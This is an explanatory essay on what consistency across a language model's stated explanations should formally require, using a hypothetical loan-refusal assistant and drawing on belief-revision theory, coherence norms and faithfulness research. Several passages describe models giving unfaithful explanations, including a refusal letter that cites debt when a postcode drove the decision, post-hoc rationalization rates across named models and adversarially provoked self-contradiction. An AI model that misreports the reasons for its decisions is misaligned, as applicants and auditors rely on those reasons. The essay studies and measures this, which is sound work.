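# What consistency across an AI system's explanations should formally require

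## What an explanation commits a system to

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give reasons for their answers, for example when a user asks why a model recommended one treatment over another or turned down an application. Explanations from different conversations do not always fit together. A model may leave out a factor that settled an earlier case, or deny something it earlier affirmed. Some of these mismatches are faults, but others are what anyone would expect from a sensible adviser who has learned something new or is answering a different question. Philosophers, logicians and legal theorists developed most of the tools for telling the two apart, with human believers and human judges in mind.

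Bank lending is a good test case because the law already requires lenders to give reasons. Under a rule dating from 1976, a US creditor that refuses credit must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) recounts. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, it is more useful for applicants to learn that they moved too recently or already owe too much than to hear only that they fell short of a lender's standards. Language models can now give reasons for credit decisions. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a model tuned to decide mortgage applications and explain the decisions. Expert underwriters and prospective customers both preferred its explanations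 to those of an untuned model.

### Dana's application

Suppose an assistant of that kind, a single language model, both screens loan applications and writes the letters. Dana applies for a personal loan. She has a steady income and no missed payments, but her credit history is only 14 months long, and debt repayments take $1,800 of the $4,000 she earns each month. The assistant refuses the loan, citing her high debt.

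To compare this explanation with any other, an auditor needs a five-part record of each, not just the letter.

| Part of the record | In Dana's case |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the bank grant this loan, and why or why not? |
| Context | A personal loan without collateral; repayments above 40 percent of income count as high |
| Information available | Dana's file as it stood on Monday |
| Answer | Refuse |
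| Stated reason | "Your debt is high." |

Suppose Dana receives another letter, with the sentence "Your debt is not high." If the assistant wrote both letters about the same loan from the same file, they form a contradiction. A contradiction is two commitments, on the same information and in the same context, that cannot both be true. This can easily happen because, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues note in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), the same model with the same input can give different answers and explanations from one run to the next.

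Suppose instead that on Tuesday the credit bureau reports a mix-up: a car loan that costs $600 a month belongs to another woman of the same name. Dana's repayments are actually $1,200, or 30 percent of her income. The new letter is then a revision, a change of commitments in response to new information. Or the new letter may concern a loan to buy a car, secured by the car, for which the bank allows repayments of up to 50 percent of income. Both letters are then right, because 45 percent is high for one loan and not for the other. This is an instance of context sensitivity, where explanations differ because the question, the standard or the circumstances differ. Dana receives the same two sentences in all of these cases.

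Context cannot include every difference between two cases, because any contradiction could then be explained away. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that removing a comma from a prompt can change a model's output. Removing a comma does not alter what Dana asked, which standard applies or what her circumstances are, so it does not excuse a contradiction.

Letters that give different reasons, however, need not conflict. A letter citing Dana's debt and one citing her short history are compatible unless each gives its reason as the main one, and even then the standard for choosing the main reason may have changed between them. The regulator's official commentary on the US rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Comment for 1002.9*, lets a lender with a credit-scoring system choose the principal reasons in more than one way. The lender can compare the applicant with people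 who only just passed, or with all applicants. Dana's debt might stand out in one comparison and her short history in the other.

### Commitments that nobody has noticed

Wording can also hide a contradiction. Suppose the assistant writes that Dana's repayments take more than 40 percent of her income, and in answer to a separate query lists her income as $4,000 and her repayments as $1,200. Neither statement explicitly denies the other, but $1,200 is 30 percent of $4,000. If a system were committed only to the sentences it produced, this would not count as a contradiction.

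The philosopher Isaac Levi, one of the founders of the theory of belief revision, built his account of rational belief around the gap between what people are committed to believing and what they have worked out. *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (1999) gives the example of Jones, who fully believes that Bill is the father of Joe and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, although he may not have worked it out and might hesitate if someone asked. When he does work it out, he fulfils that commitment without taking on a new one. People can fail to fulfil their commitments because memory fails, computation is hard or emotion interferes. In Levi's view, they still have those commitments and an obligation to do better at fulfilling them.

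The same goes for arithmetic about Dana. If an assistant lists $1,800 and $4,000 and only later calculates that the first is 45 percent of the second, it has not revised anything.

Logicians represent the commitments as a belief set, usually written K, which is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. If Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of a set A, the condition is K = Cn(K). No real mind holds such a set, because doing so would require perfect logical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) credits Levi with an interpretation that avoids this problem, in which K contains everything a person is committed to believing, which is more than the person actually believes.

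Olsson objects in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (2006) that a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment makes a person at least somewhat more likely to carry it out. The objection is stronger for a loan assistant than for Jones, because a sentence in one letter may have no effect on the next letter. This is one reason to ask whether such norms apply to language models at all.

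Levi writes about belief, but a letter is speech, and the philosophy of assertion connects the two. Shapiro's *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (2018) compares two versions of the idea that to assert something is to commit oneself to it. On the version that goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, the speaker accepts a penalty if the claim turns out false, even if the penalty is only a loss of credibility. On Robert Brandom's version, which Shapiro prefers, the speaker must answer appropriate challenges by supporting the claim, defusing the challenge or retracting the claim. The commitment stays in force until the speaker retracts the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion adds that, on Brandom's account, the hearer gains the right to claim whatever follows from the assertion. It also notes that hedges such as "probably" weaken the speaker's commitment.

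On either version, a commitment is a status under the rules of a social practice, not a state of mind. An auditor can therefore list what the assistant's letters commit it to without first deciding whether the assistant has beliefs.

Williams's *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief* describes a serious flaw in this notion. Someone whose beliefs imply an unwelcome conclusion can accept the conclusion, drop one of the beliefs, or change nothing and fail to meet the commitment. But in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a person who accepts the axioms of arithmetic and, on bad testimony, rejects Fermat's Last Theorem is committed to believing everything. Likewise, the assistant's division error would commit it to the claim that Dana has missed twenty payments. Williams looks for a remedy in Robert Stalnaker's theory of belief, which allows one person several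 belief states, each consistent on its own. A cruder rule is probably enough for an auditor. The system must give up at least one of the small group of claims that produced the contradiction, and the contradiction commits it to nothing else.

### What "because your debt is high" claims

Dana can push back against her letter in several ways, and each brings out something that the assistant has taken on.

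She can reply that her debt is not high. The letter commits the assistant to the claim that it is, and if that claim is false, the assistant has to withdraw the reason, whether or not the refusal stands.

An applicant can accept that her debt is high and still doubt that it affected the decision. A stated reason also carries a claim of relevance. Here, "because" can mean that high debt affected the decision or that high debt is a good reason for it, and either can be true without the other. US law concerns the first meaning. According to the CFPB, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may simply list "length of residence". If the age of the applicant's car was one of the principal reasons for a low score, the lender must disclose it, even when the applicant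 cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. An ordinary speaker who offers a reason normally means both, so a reader will take the assistant's letter to claim both.

Dana can also point to Omar, whose file shows the same four features and who got the loan. It is much less clear that the letter commits the assistant to anything about Omar than that it commits the assistant to claims of fact and relevance. The letter surely does not commit the assistant to refusing everyone with high debt, since another applicant might have a long credit history that offsets the debt. But if high debt counted against Dana, it would be strange if it did not count against Omar at all, and some explanation seems due. How far a reason applies beyond its own case is an old problem in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists, among the main philosophical problems,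 the questions of when two cases are the same and why the decision in an earlier case should affect a later one at all.

### Consistent, coherent, faithful, true

A set of claims is consistent if its consequences never include both a sentence and its negation. Even a poor explanation can easily meet this requirement. Suppose Dana receives a letter that reads, "We refused your loan; your income is steady and you have missed no payments." These claims are consistent, but they explain the refusal poorly because a steady income and no missed payments are reasons to approve the loan. The letter lacks coherence, which requires claims to be consistent and to support or explain one another.

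Coherence does not guarantee truth. "Your repayments take 45 percent of your income, which leaves too little for another instalment, so we refused" is coherent, and it would have been persuasive on Monday, before the credit bureau's correction showed that the figure was wrong. The letter was still faithful if the mistaken figure drove the refusal, because faithfulness is the match between a stated reason and the process that produced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that language models in general can also get an answer wrong and explain faithfully how they reached it.

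They worry more about the reverse case, in which a convincing explanation misreports what influenced the answer. Suppose Dana's debt is high but the refusal was based on her postcode. "Your debt is high" is then true, and even a reasonable ground for caution, but the letter falsely implies that her debt was the reason for the refusal. Faithfulness is therefore also a kind of truth, about the decision process rather than about Dana. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) explains that this matters so much in credit because fluent prose can make an ungrounded rationale more persuasive than the correct one.

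How to check this is a separate question. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for an applicant in the German Credit dataset. The letter names the 48-month term as the strongest factor and the checking account balance as the next. It counts as fully faithful because its values, directions and ranking match the output of SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among its inputs. But a separate scoring model had made that decision, and Claude put SHAP's list of factors into words. Dana's assistant explains its own decision without being given such a list.

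For that harder case, researchers have fallen back on testing behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a new detail into the input and checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the detail. A faithful explanation mentions the detail if and only if it changed the decision. If adding a line about Dana's postcode changes the decision and the letter doesn't mention the postcode, the letter fails the test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead uses the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. That property is better treated separately, as simulatability, because a reason might help with prediction without being what produced the answer.

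In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank doubt that such tests measure faithfulness. Most of the tests edit the input and check whether the model's answers and explanations still agree. Parcalabescu and Frank call this agreement self-consistency, which is different from the absence of contradiction among claims. They hold that a faithful explanation must pass such a test, but that an unfaithful one can pass too, because one internal process might produce the answer and another the explanation. The argument looks sound. By the same reasoning, an auditor who finds no contradictions in a thousand loan letters has not shown that the letters are faithful.

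Agreement between models doesn't prove that their answer is correct either. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), Pal, Bau and Singh took one model's written reasoning, removed any explicit statement of the answer, and gave the rest to other models. They measured how often five models gave the same answer, and called this rate "consistency", again in their own sense of the word. On a set of medical calculations, the rate rose from 25 percent to 66 percent, but some of the new agreement was on the same wrong answer.

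### At one time and over time

Levi, in a footnote about lotteries, separates requirements on what a person may fully believe at a given moment from requirements on which beliefs a person may add to those already held. Suppose a lottery has a thousand tickets, one of which must win. Each ticket is almost sure to lose, so a person might believe of each one that it will. Together, those beliefs contradict the belief that one ticket will win. The puzzle can concern either kind of requirement.

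Consistency is a requirement on the claims in force at one time, regardless of how they were adopted. Requirements on change compare the commitments before and after. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three operations: expansion adds a claim and removes nothing, contraction removes a claim, and revision adds a claim while removing whatever is necessary to keep the set consistent. (In ordinary use, "revision" covers any change of commitments in response to new information.) The credit bureau's correction calls for a revision in the technical sense. To stay consistent, the assistant has to give up the claim that Dana's debt is high when it adds that her repayments come to $1,200.

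An assistant can meet the requirement of consistency every day and still behave absurdly by changing its commitments while its information stays the same. Suppose it writes in a letter on Monday that Dana's debt is high. On Tuesday, with the same file and the same loan, it withdraws that claim and everything that rested on it, and writes that her debt is moderate. On Wednesday it goes back to calling the debt high. No day's claims contain a contradiction. If the assistant had never withdrawn Monday's claim, however, that claim would still be in force on Tuesday, and the two letters would contradict each other. An auditor who finds only the letters has to look for the withdrawal before deciding which requirement the assistant broke.

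## Why inconsistency would be a fault in a language model

A contradiction between two of the assistant's letters is a fault only if the assistant ought to be consistent, and many useful objects have no such obligation. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) calls a toaster arational because the standards of rationality do not apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because those standards do apply and the person fails to meet them. The paper argues that some language models are like the toaster in this respect and others are like the person, depending on how they were trained.

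They use "coherence norms" in a narrower sense than mutual support. These norms require that full beliefs not contradict one another and that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

### Truth as the standard for belief

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A false belief is defective simply because it is false.
2. In a model that has learned only to continue text, an internal state does its job if it helps to predict the next word, whether or not it represents the world truly.
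3. So a model of that kind has no beliefs, even if some of its internal states represent the world.
4. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give those states truth as a standard, and they can then be beliefs.
5. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so holding them conflicts with the standard for belief.

If this is right, consistency is a norm for models with training in truthfulness, and text-only models are exempt.

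The first premise separates belief from other ways of representing the world. Someone can imagine being head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake, but they do make one if they falsely believe they are head chef, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen.

An obvious reply to the second premise is that a model needs an accurate picture of the world to predict what people write about it. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a model may build such a picture, but they point out that its purpose would still be prediction, and a simpler, false picture would serve that purpose if it predicted the text better.

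The fourth premise is the least secure. Developers usually train a model towards answers that people rate highly. As Hofweber and colleagues concede, raters can reward only what they believe to be true. They may also reward answers for being helpful or concise, and if they prefer a pleasant falsehood, the state that produced it has done what training selected it to do. Arithmetic can be scored without relying on anyone's opinion, but whether $1,800 a month is too much debt for Dana is not a question of arithmetic. Truth is probably one standard among several for the assistants people use. That may be enough, since human beliefs also serve comfort and loyalty, and few people think this frees them to contradict themselves.

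Hofweber and colleagues mention two other routes to the same standard. A model could receive images from a camera and respond to them as people respond to what they see, or its developers could choose the training text because it is true. Text that happens to be true would not be enough, because a state's function depends on what it is for.

People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so a mind that represents it properly should contain none either. Language models learn from internet text, which is full of contradictions, and a model that reproduces them has in one sense learned to predict that text well. Training for truthfulness adds a second norm without removing the first, which is to predict text accurately. We therefore can't tell from a model's contradictory answers alone whether it has failed to represent the world properly or has predicted text successfully.

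To separate the two, an experimenter would have to control how consistent the training text is. Nobody can do this for the huge collections used to train current models, since checking even simple logical formulas for consistency can be extremely hard. Hofweber and colleagues describe small-scale companion work in which a new model was trained on partly artificial text. The model's probabilities varied with the degree of inconsistency in the text. They take this to favour the view that rational norms have some effect on models.

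The conflict of norms is more relevant to why the loan assistant contradicts itself than to whether the contradiction is a fault, because the bank did not install the assistant to reproduce the internet's disagreements.

### Degrees of belief from yes and no

Few of the assistant's judgments about an applicant are all-or-nothing. To extend the argument to credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, Hofweber and colleagues need a way to read them from a model that assigns probabilities only to words. They propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and looking at how likely it is to say yes.

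The probability of the word "yes" alone would be too low, because the model might say "indeed" or "sure" instead. So they add up the probabilities of all the replies that express assent, and call the total as(p). This is still too low as a measure of belief, since some probability goes to replies that avoid the question. They therefore add up the replies that express dissent as well, call that total ds(p), and take the ratio:

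cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose the assistant is asked whether Dana's debt is high. It gives a total probability of 0.42 to replies that assent, 0.18 to replies that dissent, and 0.40 to replies such as "I cannot discuss individual customers." Its credence that her debt is high is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18), or 0.7. Asked whether her debt is *not* high, it gives 0.30 to assent and 0.20 to dissent, so its credence in the negation is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 0.6. The two credences add up to 1.3, although the laws of probability require them to add up to 1.

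The definition deliberately allows this. If it counted assent to a claim's denial as dissent from the claim, no model could fail the test. The definition also excludes replies such as "I am quite sure that p", because counting them would assume part of the answer to a separate question, whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence.

The method would fail on a model that lies, because the model's "yes" would not express what it believed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to measure lying by first identifying a model's beliefs from the answers it gives consistently across related questions. This is reasonable for measuring lying, but it makes contradictory beliefs hard to find, since a model that gave contradictory answers would seem to have no belief on the matter. Hofweber and colleagues, by contrast, can describe such a model as irrational.

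### Why incoherent credences cost accuracy

One objection to credences of 0.7 and 0.6 is that a different pair would be closer to the truth whatever the facts about Dana are. The usual measure of closeness is the Brier score, which counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, then adds up the squared differences between the credences and those values. A lower score means the credences are closer to the truth.

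| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 | 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

Subtracting 0.15 from each credence in the first pair removes the excess of 0.3 and gives the second pair, which does better by exactly 0.045 in either case. On a graph with one credence on each axis, the two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both lie on the line where the credences add up to 1. Moving from a point off the line straight towards the line reduces the distance to every point on it, including both possible truths.

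The philosopher James Joyce proved a general version of this result in 1998, and Hofweber and colleagues apply it to models that aim at truth. For any credences that break the laws of probability, some credences that obey them are more accurate in every possible situation. If credences already obey the laws, no alternative is more accurate in every situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the result holds for a broad family of accuracy measures besides the Brier score.

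Coherent credences can still be inaccurate. If Dana's debt is high, credences of 0.1 and 0.9 score 1.62, far worse than the incoherent pair. The argument also assumes that accuracy about a claim matters equally in all possible situations. The encyclopedia reports that Ben Levinstein showed the argument fails without this assumption. A bank, for example, might well care more about having judged Dana's debt correctly if she later fails to repay.

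A similar argument about full beliefs reveals a gap in the fifth premise. Suppose each true belief scores one point and each false one loses two. Someone who believes two incompatible claims scores minus one if one of them is true and minus four if neither is. Believing neither scores zero, which is better in both cases. But in the earlier lottery, now with ten tickets, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose has nine true beliefs and one false one, and scores seven. Giving up all ten beliefs would reduce that score to zero.

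The aim of truth supports a firm ban on pairs of claims that contradict each other, but the case against inconsistency weakens as the set of claims grows. An assistant might write a thousand letters, each very likely correct, and add that a few of them must contain mistakes. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after the author who stands by every claim in a book but admits in the preface that some are surely wrong. The assistant's claims are jointly inconsistent, but it is hard to see which of them it should withdraw.

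Current models break the laws of probability. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), at most 0.21 percent of the measured sets of related probabilities were exactly coherent, though most needed only modest adjustments. Since almost every set fails an exact test, an auditor should measure the size of each violation. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, by which the probability of an event is the weighted average of its probabilities under each possible condition. The models differed about 4.5-fold in how well they followed it. Persistent violations depended on the particular question and signalled errors about the truth. The mathematical argument does not guarantee this link between incoherence and error, so the finding is evidence that looking for incoherence is useful in practice.

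### Evidence inside a conversation

Hofweber and colleagues do not extend their argument to norms for how beliefs should change. The best-known such norm is to update credences by Bayes' theorem. When a person learns E, their new credence in p should equal their old credence that p and E are both true, divided by their old credence in E. This norm presupposes evidence, and Hofweber and colleagues hold that it is unclear what evidence would be for a language model. The model does not perceive anything, and even a model trained on pictures from comic books has not observed the world by being trained on them. Developers can change a model's beliefs by further training or by editing its internal parameters, but Hofweber and colleagues regard this as something that happens to the model, not as the model responding to reasons. However its beliefs change, the model should still be consistent afterwards.

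This seems too restrictive for a model in use. Hofweber and colleagues themselves say that people get evidence from what others tell them as well as from perception. When the credit bureau's correction appears in the assistant's prompt, the assistant receives the same kind of testimony that a human loan officer would. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) supplies evidence this way, as text, and asks models for their best guess and the probability that it is correct. An assistant that can search the bureau's database can also get evidence beyond what people choose to tell it, because the search result depends on what the database contains, much as an officer's observation depends on what is in the file.

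A model's parameters stay the same during a conversation, so a defender could answer that the model doesn't change and simply gives one output for Monday's text and another for Tuesday's. This answer works only if the parameters are what has the beliefs. If the beliefs belong to the model as it runs in one conversation, its state does change when it receives the correction.

Some philosophers, including Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss, also deny that there are any norms on how beliefs change, even for people (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Structural Rationality*, 2023). On that view, the assistant's claims at each moment would only need to fit the evidence available then. The assistant would still violate this weaker norm if it repeated on Tuesday that Dana's debt is high, despite having the correction. But an assistant that changed its mind without new evidence would not necessarily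 violate it. Faulting that change requires a norm against dropping beliefs arbitrarily, which other philosophers accept.

### Whether consistency matters for its own sake

Suppose the assistant tells Dana in one letter that her debt is high and in another that it is not. One of the letters is false, and the evidence cannot adequately support both. The false or unsupported letter may seem to be the whole problem, and the contradiction only a sign of it.

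Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational*, argues that there are no reasons to comply with rational requirements in general. Daoust summarises Kolodny's position on consistency as the view that what matters is having beliefs that are true, or likely to be true on the evidence, and avoiding beliefs that are false or unlikely to be true. A person who has done that for each belief has no further duty to make them consistent.

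This explanation seems incomplete in some cases. The evidence might allow a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in a claim, and either 0.40 or 0.39 in its negation. Someone who chooses 0.61 for the claim and 0.40 for the negation has made two permissible choices, but together they break the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports such cases as a common objection to explaining incoherence entirely by the failure to respond to reasons. In lending, the room for reasonable disagreement may be much wider. If the bank's evidence allows Dana's risk of default to be anywhere from 10 to 20 percent, the assistant could use 10 percent to set her credit limit and 20 percent to set her interest rate. Each figure is reasonable on its own, but she could fairly complain that the assistant used both.

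In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip argues that coherence has a distinct role even if people don't always have a reason to be coherent. On this account, mental states are incoherent if having them partly consists in being disposed to give up at least one when they are all in plain view. Worsnip's example is someone who says, "I intend to tell my friend, the only way is to call her today, and I have no intention of calling." This sounds like a joke because a person who meant it would not intend to tell the friend.

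Worsnip's account suggests an experiment in which an auditor shows the assistant both of Dana's letters and sees whether it gives up one of the claims. If it calmly maintained both, the account would give some reason to doubt that it had ever believed them. Giving one up would be weaker evidence of belief than it looks, since the assistant might be responding to the hint that something was wrong. Worsnip is describing human agents, so applying the account to a language model is conjecture.

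Kolodny and Worsnip could agree that something has gone wrong with Dana's letters, but their disagreement matters more for how to fix it. A consistency requirement does not by itself determine which claim to give up, so the assistant could satisfy it by withdrawing the true letter and keeping the false one. Kolodny's view directs attention to Dana's file. A developer who rewarded a model only for consistency might get one that made the same mistakes every time.

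### What readers rely on

One reason to want consistent explanations from a language model is that people act on them, and this reason holds whether or not the model has beliefs. A railway timetable that lists two departure times for the same train is defective because passengers plan their journeys by it. Suppose Dana uses her savings to pay off part of her debt because she read in the first letter that it was high. If she then reads in a second letter, about the same loan and the same file, that the debt was not high, at least one of the letters was false. If she had received both at once, she would not have known whether to pay off the debt or save the money.

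The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists being interpretable by others as one proposed reason to be coherent. It also records the standard objection that people may not always have a reason to be interpretable. That objection has little force for a lender, which must legally tell applicants why it refused them.

The argument from reliance applies even to text-only models, which Hofweber and colleagues exempt, once somebody uses one to write to customers. It doesn't apply to ten rival explanations that a model produces in a brainstorming session, because nobody relies on them and their inconsistency does no harm. Also, two letters that agree on a falsehood may mislead Dana more than two that conflict, because a conflict would at least prompt her to ask. Reliance is therefore a reason to find and correct the false letter, not just to make the letters agree.

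### One answer, one conversation or one model?

The argument from truth applies to whatever has the beliefs, and the argument from reliance applies to whatever readers treat as a single source. Within a single answer, these are rarely different. For example, if a letter uses the same figures to put Dana's repayments at 45 percent of her income in one paragraph and 30 percent in another, it is faulty under both arguments.

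Philosophers disagree about what would have the beliefs in a longer exchange. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) survey the candidates in *Where is the Mind?*. The model itself, meaning its design and parameters, behaves so differently in different settings that a single set of beliefs may not fit it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may pass through computers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may serve many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin favour the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation, though they take seriously two further views that involve the persona a model adopts. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that what people talk to is tied to a conversation's thread of memory, which can continue even if the company switches models halfway through.

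Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also draws on its earlier internal processing. When Llama 3 70B has read 100 words or word fragments, its next prediction draws on 64,000 connections to that processing. Keeling and Street (2026) also argue against Birch and defend the idea that the characters in such conversations could have mental states. If either reply succeeds, it is natural to require consistency across a whole conversation, and a claim the assistant makes at the start stands until the assistant withdraws it.

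Inconsistency is harder to call a fault when it occurs between separate conversations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write five pieces of reasoning about the same case, then repeatedly asked for a probability after each one. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, but usually less well than they predicted decisions that followed the same one. Conversations with the same model seem to share some beliefs and develop others by chance.

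If the believer is the model in a single conversation, two conversations that reach opposite conclusions about Dana are like two loan officers who disagree, and each may be consistent within itself. But Dana has two letters from one bank and cannot know that they came from conversations without a shared memory. The argument from reliance therefore applies in full, and the bank is responsible, since it could give the assistant access to its earlier letters.

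Different roles may excuse some differences between an assistant's answers. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing whether probabilities are coherent within one assigned role, because it is unclear whether they should agree across roles. That seems right when the bank asks an assistant to make the best case for Dana and then the best case against her. But the change of role would not excuse giving two different figures for her income.

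The system's use of "I" does not settle which unit has to be consistent. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers whether the word refers to the underlying model, all its running copies or a single conversation. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on different answers, including that "I" means a family of successive versions. If developers can train the answer, the system's use of "I" is poor evidence of which unit an earlier claim commits.

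There is the least reason to treat successive versions of a model as a single believer. Suppose the bank replaces its assistant in March, and the new version rates Dana's debt as moderate using the same file and the same standard. The new version need not agree with the old one, just as a new loan officer need not agree with a predecessor. But Dana may still be acting on February's letter, so the bank should tell her if it now thinks the letter was wrong.

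## Contradictions between stated reasons

The simplest contradiction is between a reason and its negation, as in Dana's two letters about her debt. Letters can contradict each other even when they answer different questions. If one explains why the bank refused her and the other explains how she could improve her chances, both still describe the same file, so their claims about her debt have to agree.

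Other contradictions can be detected only with background knowledge. Suppose one letter says that Dana's credit history is too short because she first borrowed money 14 months ago, and another praises her for making every monthly payment on a three-year car loan on its due date. These statements conflict because such a loan takes 36 months to pay off, even though neither directly denies the other.

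Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, give a definition that covers both examples. They translate the facts and rules of a case, and each of the model's answers, into logical formulas. The answers are consistent if all the formulas can be true together. An answer of "unknown" adds no formula, because it doesn't commit the model either way. The definition doesn't specify how much background to include in the facts and rules. An auditor should probably include only Dana's file and what no lender would dispute, or the auditor's mistakes will count against the assistant.

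A set of claims can also be inconsistent even when every pair of them is consistent. Suppose three letters compare the factors that counted against Dana. The first says her debt counted more than her short history, the second says her short history counted more than the size of the loan, and the third says the size of the loan counted more than her debt. Any two of these claims can be true of the same decision, but not all three.

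Checking statements in larger groups can still miss a contradiction. Suppose the bank sorts applicants into two risk bands, and the assistant writes that Dana is in the same band as Omar, Omar in the same band as Priya, Priya in the same band as Luis, and Luis in a different band from Dana. Any three of these statements can be true together, but not all four. With a chain of 100 applicants, an auditor could check every group of 99 statements and find nothing wrong. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses such a chain to show how a conflict can depend on every claim in a set.

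Such a conflict is called a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a group of claims that cannot all be true, though the rest could be if any one were dropped. "Your debt is high" and "Your debt is not high" are a two-claim example. The method of He and colleagues finds these groups by asking a language model whether selected claims are consistent, then deletes as few claims as it can. This is sensible for a report assembled from many documents, but it could go badly wrong with Dana's letters. If two letters repeat a false figure and one corrects it, the smallest repair deletes the correction.

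### Searching for contradictory explanations

*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment on whether a model would contradict its own explanations. The model, much simpler than today's chatbots, was trained on about 570,000 examples. It read two sentences, wrote an explanation of how they were related, and used the explanation to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither.

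The search worked backwards from an explanation the model had already given:

1. Write statements that contradict the explanation, by deleting a "not" or by changing its pattern. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously", for example, becomes "Eat implies sleep".
2. Give each of these statements, along with the original first sentence, to another network trained to guess which second sentence would lead to such an explanation.
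3. Show the guessed sentence to the original model, with the first sentence unchanged.
4. Count a success only if the model's new explanation matches one of the contradictory statements word for word.

In one case the first sentence described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. The model labeled "A guy is outside in the snow" as implied by this sentence, and generated the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. It labeled "The guy is outside" as contradicting the same sentence, with the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside.

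Camburu and colleagues started from 9,824 test items and found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, 540 of them distinct. They checked 100 of the distinct pairs by hand and judged that 82 came from realistic sentences. This suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.51 percent of the test items.

Users might not encounter contradictions at that rate, because the search specifically targeted them. Three attempts to find contradictions by reading the model's explanations found none. But the search required an exact match, so it must have missed contradictions that were worded differently. The experiment is good evidence that the model could contradict itself, but it doesn't reliably measure how often it did.

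A contradiction between explanations does not show that either one is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two questions about the same picture, with one explanation stating that there is a dog in it and the other that there is not. The model may have detected the dog when processing one question but not the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the flaw would be in how the model processes images. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) presents consistency checks as one way to investigate faithfulness, but a failed check does not show whether the flaw is in the explanation or in the decision.

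### The same question in reverse

More recent models contradict themselves on ordinary questions, even when nobody searches for wording that provokes it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as whether one film came out later than another, and then asked again with the names swapped. Exactly one of the two answers should be yes. They used 4,834 such pairs, mostly about obscure films, books, people and places, and removed questions that seemed ambiguous. They estimated that about 2 percent of the remaining pairs were still ambiguous.

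Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning in writing before each yes or no. Arcuschin and colleagues classified a pair as unfaithful if it met three criteria:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. It might be right ten times out of ten on one and at most five times out of ten on the other.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no on the whole group of similar questions, such as those about which book is shorter. Half the correct answers in each group were yes, and the model's answers had to depart from an even split by at least 5 percentage points.
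- The question with the lower accuracy was the one on which this lean favoured the wrong answer.

The criteria select cases where a general bias seems to determine the answer, while the written reasoning is only about films or rivers. Arcuschin and colleagues call this implicit post-hoc rationalization.

| Model | Pairs classified as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
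| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
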